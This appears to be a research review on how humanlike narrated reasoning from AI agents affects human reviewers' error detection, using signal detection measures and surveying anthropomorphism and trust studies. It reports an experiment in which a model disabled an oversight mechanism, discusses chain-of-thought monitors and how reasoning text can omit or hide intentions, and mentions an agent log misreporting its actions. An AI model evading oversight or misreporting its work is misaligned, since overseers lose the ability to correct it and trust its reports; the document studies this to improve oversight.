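# Does humanlike presentation of AI reasoning distort how people judge an agent's actions?

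## What a reviewer of an AI agent sees and how review is measured

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions with tools rather than only answering questions as an ordinary chatbot does. It might send files, edit code, buy tickets or change server settings. Agents make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody gave them permission to do, so many products that run them have a person, the reviewer, approve, reject or check their actions. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when they see a risk that calls for it.

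Reviewers usually see a description of an agent's action rather than the action itself. Agents commonly write that description in a humanlike voice, using phrases like "I'm thinking" and giving reasons why the step made sense. This voice may make people worse at spotting wrong or unauthorised actions, and they might do better if the agent's claim, the evidence for it and the permission for the action were shown separately. Testing either idea requires specifying exactly what the reviewer saw and what "worse" means.

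### Before the action or after it

Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, lets the user intervene at most of the possible points. The user can edit the agent's plan before work starts and take over the browser midway, and must approve any irreversible action. At the end, the agent gives a final answer with a summary of the process, which the user can check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use the system. Eight of them wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back later. Someone who works that way depends heavily on the record of what the agent did. The timing of review also affects how much harm a mistake does. A reviewer can stop a mistaken deletion beforehand, but afterwards can restore the files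 only if a copy exists.

A reviewer may see only a yes-or-no request, such as one to delete certain files. The request may also come with reasoning text, which is the text a model writes before its answer or action (often called chain of thought) or a summary of that text. Narrated reasoning is reasoning text that reads like a person's account of making up their mind, usually in the first person. An event log is a record of the agent's actions, written by the surrounding software rather than the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use "trace" for whatever mixture of these the user gets. In Magentic-UI, the trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

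It is easy to lose track of who wrote which line in such a mixture. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the links in agents' records by origin. The software that runs the agent emits some links, a person or another model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. They rank declared links weakest and include the agent's stated reasons among them, because reasoning text is "an artifact the model emitted, not an observation of the computation". Even a perfect log of such text establishes only that the model wrote it. The text is faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the action.

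One of the twelve Magentic-UI users ran into a simpler version of the problem. The task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and this user added garlic puffs and fries. The user believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### One deletion, two displays

Take an invented case. A small company has asked an agent to free up space on its backup server, and the agent now proposes to delete some old backups. Here is the proposal as narration:

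> I noticed the backup server is nearly full, so I looked for files we no longer need. I found 14 old backups from the spring. I checked for newer copies to make sure we wouldn't lose anything, and since you asked me to free up space, I think it's safe to delete these. Shall I go ahead?

Here is the same proposal as a separate-field record, which shows the claim, evidence and authority in separate labelled fields. Authority here means who gave permission for an action, in what words and with what limits.

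| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete 14 files (212 GB) from the folder "billing" | Software |
| Claim | These backups are no longer needed | Agent |
| Evidence | File listing, 09:14: newer copies exist for 11 of the 14 files | Software |
| Authority | Office manager, 09:02: "Free up space on the backup server, but leave billing alone" | Software, from the manager's message |

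Most people would presumably reject the deletion on the second display, and many might approve it on the first. We would learn almost nothing about humanlike voice from that difference, because the displays differ in layout, content and the source of the lines as well as in voice. The narration omits the folder's name, the three files without copies and the limit on the permission, so a reviewer who sees only the narration can't spot a problem in those facts.

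A fair test changes only one of four features: voice, layout, content or source. To test voice, the experimenter could compare "I looked for newer copies and found 11" with "Search for newer copies: 11 found", shown in the same place on the same screen. To test layout, the experimenter could show identical sentences as a paragraph and in labelled rows. To test content, the experimenter could add the missing facts about the billing folder to the narration while keeping it in the first person. Source is harder to test because the line about the 11 copies would have to be identical whether the agent or the software supplied it, and the reviewer would need some way of knowing which did. Two versions of each feature make sixteen possible displays, so few experiments will cover them all. A company choosing between two finished screens may not care which feature changed reviewers' judgments, but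 anyone who attributes the change to voice needs to test voice separately.

Voice also combines different humanlike cues (features that suggest a mind). *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) separates these into several kinds, including linguistic cues, such as "I" and hedges like "maybe", and cognitive cues, which suggest deliberation inside the system "even when no such process exists". The pronoun and the suggestion of deliberation can appear separately, as in "I deleted 14 files" and "on reflection, deletion seems safe". An experiment that removes both at once cannot show which one mattered.

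### Three ways to judge badly

A display may lead reviewers to accept an AI's output or action when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Most worries about humanlike narration are about overreliance. But a display may also lead reviewers to reject too much, which stops sound work and takes up the time of whoever has to review it again.

Reviewers may also misread why the agent acted without this changing their verdict. Suppose two reviewers reject the backup deletion, one because they saw that the manager had excluded the billing folder, and the other because they decided that the agent is careless about data loss. Both verdicts count as correct, but the second reviewer will try to fix the wrong problem and will judge the next request with the same mistaken view of the agent. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice,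 mention the related complication that an AI's prediction can be correct while its explanation is incorrect, and the reverse. To find misreadings, an experimenter has to ask reviewers what the agent checked and whose instruction it acted on, then compare their answers with the record. The record can show which folder the agent opened, but it shows much less often why the agent opened it.

Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. The narration about the backups fails the first condition. A forty-page trace with the word "billing" on page 31 would meet the first but probably fail the second. Misreading the agent's motive fails the third, and it can happen even when every fact is visible.

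### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

An experimenter who knows which actions were wrong can count how often a reviewer approves wrong actions and rejects sound ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed a signal detection approach to human oversight, based on a theory that psychologists developed for people who must decide whether a faint signal is present. When the theory is applied to agents, every action gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong actions give a stronger impression on average, but some sound actions look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any action whose impression of wrongness passes a threshold.

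The verdicts then depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how different wrong and sound actions seem to the reviewer. Response bias is where the reviewer's threshold sits, a general readiness to approve or reject whatever the quality of the action. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use the same two measures to study why people detect less during long periods of monitoring. A falling detection rate could mean that people have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or only that they have become less willing to report a target.

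Estimating the pair takes two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer rejects. The false alarm rate F is the share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity and c is response bias. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion is there because percentage points are not all equally hard to win: getting from 89% to 99% takes a far bigger improvement than getting from 50% to 60%. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer rejects wrong and sound actions at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. With these labels a positive c means a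 lean towards approving.

Now suppose reviewers judge 200 actions, 20 of them wrong, with one of two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions rejected, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Sound actions rejected, of 180 | 18 | 45 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.35 |
| c | about 0.5 | 0 |

Reviewers are slightly worse at telling wrong actions from sound ones with display B, although B would look better in a study that reported only the hit rate. With B, they catch three more wrong actions by rejecting more actions overall, including 27 more sound ones. If reviewers with display A lowered their threshold for rejection until they also rejected a quarter of the sound actions, the formula predicts that they would catch about 16 of the 20 wrong ones, one more than with B. So on these figures, even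 someone who worries far more about missed errors than needless stops should keep display A and tell reviewers to be stricter.

Plain accuracy would also mislead, because when wrong actions are rare, a reviewer can score well by approving everything. Reviewers judge 174 of the 200 actions correctly with A and 150 with B, but a reviewer who approved all of them without reading would judge 180 correctly.

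The figures are also imprecise. With only 20 wrong actions, each one changes H by five percentage points, and one more catch under display B would raise its d′ to about 1.52 and close nearly the whole gap. A real experiment would need many more planted errors to distinguish a difference this small from chance. The formulas also assume that reviewers' impressions of wrong actions vary as much as their impressions of sound ones, which may not be true. Finally, z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so the formulas don't work for a reviewer who approves everything. Analysts usually handle this by replacing a count of zero with half an action.

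People have scored poorly on this measure when judging AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in an average of 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. (The paper counts following correct advice as a hit, the reverse of the labels here, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c.) In the four datasets where the AI also gave explanations, the paper found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination. However, these people were weighing a diagnosis or a label against their own first guess, whereas a reviewer facing a request to delete 14 files has usually not made one.

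### Why a trust rating will not do instead

Many studies ask reviewers how much they trust the agent, which is much easier than measuring whether they detect its errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the usual distinction between trust, an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, and reliance, a choice about what to do. Error detection differs from both because it depends on whether reviewers make different choices about wrong actions than about sound ones.

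How much people say they trust a machine is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research on automation and found that people who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the machine more; the average correlation was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 military aviators in a simulated multitasking exercise and found that neither general nor momentary trust predicted how much they used the automation, though a sample that small could easily have missed a moderate link. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave many reasons for distrusting AI,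 including invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, reports that two trust scales responded when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and that the shorter one predicted people's intention to rely on it. But even if trust perfectly predicted behaviour, a single overall rating could not show how well a reviewer tells wrong actions from sound ones. A reviewer who trusts the agent more would approve more of both, so the rating would track response bias, while d′ could rise, fall or stay the same. Separate ratings for each action, with the right answers known, would be more useful, because the analyst could treat them as a graded form of approving and rejecting.

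*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of chain-of-thought explanations, measures error detection, agreement and trust separately. Participants flag errors in the reasoning, say whether they agree with the verdict, and rate on a seven-point scale whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. Confidence also needs to be measured separately. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned trace with twelve people, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

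## Why humanlike narration might mislead reviewers, or help them

Researchers have given several reasons why humanlike narration might change reviewers' judgment, and some expect it to help. Most were writing about robots, chatbots or puzzles, so applying their arguments to agents that delete files takes an extra step. Their accounts also differ on whether a humanlike voice would shift reviewers' response bias, which stricter instructions might correct, or lower their sensitivity, which is harder to fix.

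### Seeing a mind in the text

People differ a good deal in how readily they anthropomorphise (attribute human traits or mental states to things that aren't human). Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, explained this variation with three factors. People anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they need to understand or predict the thing in front of them, and when they lack human company.

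Narrated reasoning should work mainly through the first factor. A line such as "I checked for newer copies to make sure we wouldn't lose anything" makes it easy to imagine a careful colleague. If the reviewer has no other way to explain the action, the second factor should add to this. But the theory covers when people see a mind in something, not whether they approve of what it does. A reviewer can think an agent was careful without approving a bad deletion.

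In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) warn against confusing a humanlike design with what people infer from it. If a robot with eyes backs away from someone, one person may think it is frightened and another that it is polite, while an engineer may think neither. So an experimenter who replaces "I" with "the system" still has to ask readers whether they now see the agent differently.

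In a 1994 experiment, people seemed to treat a computer socially even though it never called itself "I". Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. They rated the teaching 5.6 out of 10 on average when answering on the same computer, and 4.5 when answering on an identical one in the next room, much as people rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is asking. Findings like this led to the theory that computers are social actors, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, whatever their experience. However, each group had only about ten students. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7.

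Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way only to new technology, but notes that today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. If reviewers are polite to agents, they should lean towards approving their actions, but their sensitivity need not fall. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect should fade in people who review agents every day.

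Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, doubt that people defer to something just because it seems to have a mind. They point out that humans have minds, yet there are many humans nobody would ask to calculate a drug dose. They call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". On their account, humanlike reasoning text makes a system seem capable of weighing evidence, and people defer to it if they also believe that it weighs evidence better than they do. That belief draws on an older assumption that machines are precise and objective. In the extreme case, people let the system's reasons replace their own instead of weighing the two together. In one medical study they cite, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

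They also think humanlike language may encourage people to generalise too far from one success. A person who understands invoices can probably understand a backup schedule, so a reviewer who thinks the agent "understands" invoices may trust it with backups on that basis alone.

Lack and colleagues offer an argument without new data, but it leads to a more specific prediction than the politeness explanation does. Humanlike narration should make reviewers approve more wrong actions when they think the agent knows more than they do, and should make little difference when they think it is a beginner. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both the narration and the agent's apparent expertise. An experiment that varied only the narration might find a large effect or none, depending on how much its participants already thought AI knew.

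### Explanations as signs of competence

Reviewers may also respond to features of an explanation that aren't specifically humanlike, such as its length or mere presence. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues called information "placebic" when it looks like a reason but has no content. As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises their work, people notice when they get no explanation, but an empty one may satisfy them, and they examine the content only if something prompts them to, which a larger inconvenience can do. So a reviewer might accept "I'm deleting these files because they are no longer required" when little seems to be at stake, but read more carefully when the folder holds the company's accounts.

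In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. They showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others came with a short or long rationale. The long rationales from GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, had a median length of 115 words.

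People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The researchers also estimated the probability that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for someone guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no rationale. Longer explanations therefore raised people's confidence (response bias) but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity), which stayed close to guessing. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the answers, and the models are now old. All the versions in this experiment used "I", so it did not test the effect of first-person voice.

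Another result from the same experiment counts in favour of humanlike phrases. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it gave to its answer), people's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than it did with the models' ordinary explanations. A first-person hedge can therefore help a reviewer if it tracks how likely the model is to be right.

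*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that presenting such text as an explanation is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads its users. It also argues that people who later discover that the explanations don't describe how the model works may lose even the trust that the system deserves.

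If length and fluency are what persuade reviewers, a long impersonal paragraph should mislead them as much as a long first-person one, and a short first-person statement like "I deleted 14 files" should mislead them little.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose whether to rely on an AI, so overreliance is not an unavoidable bias. People can accept the AI's answer with no effort, or engage with the task by doing it themselves or checking the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier. The researchers argue that earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To check a calorie estimate for a photographed meal, for example, people had to assess a separate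 estimate for each ingredient.

In a simple version of this choice, a reviewer checks an action when

pL > k

where p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss from approving a wrong action, and k is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the error.) Suppose a reviewer thinks that one request in 20 is wrong and that a wrong deletion would take an hour to repair. Checking is then worth up to three minutes. If the reviewer would have to search a trace for ten minutes, it makes sense to approve without looking. If a labelled row shows the manager's instruction, it makes sense to read it.

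Voice doesn't appear in the inequality, so reviewers should catch errors equally often with two displays that put the same facts in the same places. But voice could affect p. If a fluent narrator makes the reviewer think that only one request in 100 is wrong, checking is worth just 36 seconds. A humanlike voice could therefore do harm even if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort.

They tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave explanations. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

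Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar conclusion. They listed 29 comparisons from published experiments and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 the team didn't do better, and in three it did better even without explanations. In the other five, the team did better only with explanations, and these were the only comparisons in which the explanation let people verify the answer. Because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after their results had been published, this pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

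Fok and Weld call the faithfulness of an explanation "largely irrelevant" to decisions of this kind. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, anyone can follow it to the exit, however the AI found it. Some claims are easier to confirm than to refute. For example, a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld also exclude the auditing of AI systems, where how the AI reached its answer may matter a great deal. For a single deletion, a reviewer can quickly check whether the agent had permission if the display quotes the instruction, but no layout will make it easy to check whether anyone will miss the files next year.

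### Whether the reasoning text means anything

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, think it is a mistake to describe a model's reasoning text as "thinking". Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever text came before them. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but when a model outputs "aha", Kambhampati and colleagues argue, the only change is that its input now contains one more token (a word or piece of a word). The model may just be imitating how people write when they work through problems.

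Much of their evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They wanted reasoning text that a program could mark as right or wrong, which is nearly impossible with pages of ordinary English. The training text listed the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm: which squares it considered, which it had finished with, and each square's distance from the start and estimated distance from the goal. After training, a program replayed the steps each model wrote and marked the whole text invalid if any step broke the rules.

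The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the search steps from a different one. These models solved 83.3% of mazes like those in the training data, compared with 79.9% for models trained on the right steps and 10.0% for models trained on paths alone. On a second type of maze, with caves and loops, the models trained on the wrong steps solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on the right steps.

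Further training that rewarded correct paths made the text even less reliable in some cases. On the mazes with caves, it raised the score of the model trained on the right steps from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A reviewer who accepted only answers with valid steps would have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

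These maze experiments differ greatly from an agent explaining why it wants to delete some backups. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers mismatched the text on purpose. Before the further training, models that had learned from the right steps wrote valid steps for 97.7% of the familiar mazes they solved. The experiments show that reasoning text can improve a model's answers without being about the problem, but they can't show how often this happens in a large commercial model. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their argument to the raw text. Most companies show users only a summary, which may reflect what produced the answer even less accurately.

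Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for tool calls, such as the command that deletes 14 files. The software must be able to execute a tool call, and the call commits the agent to an action that may be irreversible. They advise people to verify the result instead of reading the preceding text. If they are right, reviewers who see only an agent's tool calls and results should catch at least as many errors as reviewers who also see its reasoning. Reviewers who don't see the reasoning may catch more, since Kambhampati and colleagues report that reasoning text made people in their experiment more likely to accept wrong answers.

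### What readable reasoning can give away

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want developers to keep reasoning text readable because it sometimes contains an explicit bad intention, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An event log would show the transfer, but a reviewer might have to search for the source of the instruction, which the agent's sentence identifies as a website rather than the user.

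They give two reasons to expect such admissions. First, a model may tend to write down its reasoning, though further training could remove this tendency. Second, it may need to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems. Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it, so a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the text. Models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do, though the text could in principle be an unreadable code.

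Kambhampati and colleagues reply that any readable meaning may be a coincidence. Neither side thinks the text is a complete record of the computation, but it can be useful without being complete. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and that its reasoning text contains a suspicious remark for 40 of the wrong actions and 9 of the sound ones. Such a remark should worry a reviewer, because 40 of the 49 actions with one, or 82%, are wrong. But 60 of the 951 actions without one are also wrong, so the absence of a suspicious remark lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to about 6%. A reviewer who takes clean text as proof of a sound action will miss those 60 errors. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that harmless-looking text can create a false sense of safety.

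They are mainly concerned with automated monitors, programs that read the text and flag suspicious passages. They make no recommendation about showing the text to users, because showing it might put pressure on developers to train models to write text that merely looks safe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, the text may state it illegibly, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even when the information is clear. A reassuring voice could contribute to the third failure when the reader is human. Omission may be a growing problem, since recent models can do more without writing anything down. However, the paper found that training could make reasoning text more useful to monitors.

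Treating an agent as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, may also help reviewers predict what it will do. A reviewer who thinks that the agent "wants" free disk space can guess that it will target the largest folders and check whether it was allowed to touch them. Lack and colleagues accept that such descriptions can help people understand a system and delegate tasks to it. The benefit depends on readers attributing the right goal to the agent, which they may not do.

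### Seeing intentions that may not be there

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, worry that researchers find intentions in AI systems too easily. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became famous as evidence of real language. But researchers noted the most impressive signs without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that one "sentence" of 16 signs consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange.

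Reviewers could misread narrated reasoning in a similar way. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes took an unethical step, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. A reviewer who read only the model's first-person reasoning might conclude that it wanted to escape control, while one who also saw the instruction might conclude that the model had followed it too literally.

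Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems scheme, but ask for control conditions, clearer theories and less unjustified talk of what models "want" or "know". They have no data on people who review agents, but their argument suggests that narrated reasoning would lead reviewers to reject some sound actions because of an odd phrase, and to blame the agent's motives for problems caused by a vague instruction. Reviewers might also approve wrong actions because the narration sounds sensible. The wrongful rejections and approvals could cancel out in the overall approval rate even as sensitivity, the ability to tell sound actions from wrong ones, fell.

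### Rival predictions

Vasconcelos and colleagues made explicit predictions about overreliance. Most of the other entries below apply an argument to a case its proponents didn't discuss.

| Account | Humanlike voice, same facts | Reasoning text removed, actions still shown | Claim, evidence and authority in separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution (Epley and colleagues; computers as social actors) | More approvals, if reviewers are polite to the agent | Fewer approvals | Little change unless the wording also becomes less humanlike |
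| Perceived expertise (Lack and colleagues) | More wrong actions approved, if the agent seems to know more than the reviewer | Fewer wrong actions approved, on the same condition | Little change unless the agent seems less expert |
| Persuasion (Steyvers and colleagues) | Little change if length stays the same | Fewer approvals of sound and wrong actions | Fewer approvals if the account becomes shorter |
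| Verification cost (Vasconcelos and colleagues; Fok and Weld) | No change | No change unless the text made checking quicker | Higher sensitivity where checking becomes quicker |
| Unreliable text (Kambhampati and colleagues) | More wrong actions approved | Fewer wrong actions approved | Higher sensitivity if the evidence comes from tool calls and results |
| Readable reasoning (Korbak and colleagues) | No change if the text reveals as much | More errors missed where the text gave them away | More errors missed if the fields leave out revealing remarks |
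| Over-suspicion (Summerfield and colleagues) | More sound actions rejected and more motives misread | Fewer sound actions rejected | Fewer motives misread if the instruction is visible |

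## Experiments that make the system seem more or less human

The direct way to test such predictions is to show people the same system in more and less humanlike forms and compare their judgments. Researchers have done this by varying photographs, names, dialects, robot bodies and job titles. Most asked people how much they trusted the system. Some recorded whether people took its advice or trusted it with money, but very few counted the errors people caught.

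### Stated trust

Early experiments suggested that humanlike design reliably increases trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. Natarajan and Gombolay varied several features of robots and found that humanlikeness was one of the strongest predictors of trust and compliance.

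Humanlike words alone seem to have less effect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 AI products and wrote two short descriptions of each. One used humanlike terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one of each pair described in humanlike terms, and chose which they would trust more or which would give its users better output. When asked which they would trust more, they chose the product with the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%.

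With so many choices, a large average effect is unlikely, but the method could easily have missed a small one. Each pair contained two different products, and people often strongly preferred one of them. In the first of the two studies, 81% chose a shopping assistant called Shoppr over one called WardrobEase, so the wording could sway only the few who were nearly undecided. The average also combines opposite results, since people tended to prefer the humanlike description of two recommender systems but the plain description of a legal system called Judy. Nobody used any of these products, so the study tested advertising copy rather than the way a system talks.

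Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between a chatbot and 115 participants, whose average age was 21. Each interaction was about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For half the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the other half, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each quality had three levels, and participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions.

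| Quality raised from lowest to highest level | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy did make it seem more human, but didn't significantly change trust. This fits Lack and colleagues' view that people defer to a system because it seems capable, and not simply because it seems to have a mind. But the researchers' instructions changed the content of the chatbot's answers as well as their tone. People may have trusted the competent version more because it gave better answers, which would be sensible. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether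 users would accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. They varied three humanlike cues separately: the adviser's picture (a photograph of a person or an image of a computer), its name ("David" or a bot number) and its conversation style (friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural). The conversation style also included small signals, such as dots on the screen while the adviser was "thinking".

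The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph by 0.20 and the name by 0.01. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser.

The paper nevertheless concludes that humanlikeness makes advice seem less risky by increasing trust. This conclusion is based on a correlation in which people who found the adviser more human also trusted it more, whichever version they saw. Trust could equally have made the adviser seem more human, or some people may give high ratings to everything. The correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk was also mixed. Among people who said they knew a lot about finance, those who found the adviser more human tended to think its recommendation was riskier.

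### Advice taken and money entrusted

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) recorded what people did after a robot disagreed with them. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

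In the first experiment, with 135 people, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen. When it disagreed, people changed their answers 58% of the time. The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three robots:

- A humanoid with facial expressions and gestures, which reacted aloud to people's choices with remarks such as "I don't agree", changed people's answers in 67.9% of disagreements.
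- A camera-equipped machine that made the same spoken remarks changed them in 68.9%.
- The same machine, giving only its verdict in a text box, changed them in 65.1%.

A humanlike body therefore added nothing to humanlike speech, and speech added three or four percentage points at most. Even that effect is uncertain, because each robot disagreed about 840 times in total, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points in a sample that size. Holbrook and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their model also includes the trials in which the robot agreed.

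The random advice did far more damage than the humanlike cues. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 41%. These figures combine all three robots, so they don't show whether people were worse at recognising bad advice from the humanoid. Participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who saw a wider gap changed their answers more often, which again fits Lack and colleagues' account.

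Later work has tested humanlike language without a robot. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers expected people to rely more on an assistant that talked like them.

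Speakers of African American English instead accepted slightly fewer suggestions when the assistant used that dialect, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and trusted it less. Speakers of queer slang felt more strongly that someone was there when the assistant used it, but they didn't trust the assistant more or accept significantly more of its suggestions. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while others thought the assistant was mocking them. These comparisons cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect or slang. The researchers counted all accepted suggestions together, right or wrong, so the results don't show whether sensitivity changed.

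Other experiments have used trust games, in which a player typically decides how much money to give a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to give back. Sun, Xu and Xu ran two such experiments in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, one in a Chinese laboratory and one online in the United States, each with 160 people. Participants trusted humanoid AIs more than non-humanoid ones. They also placed more trust in AIs from their own social group.

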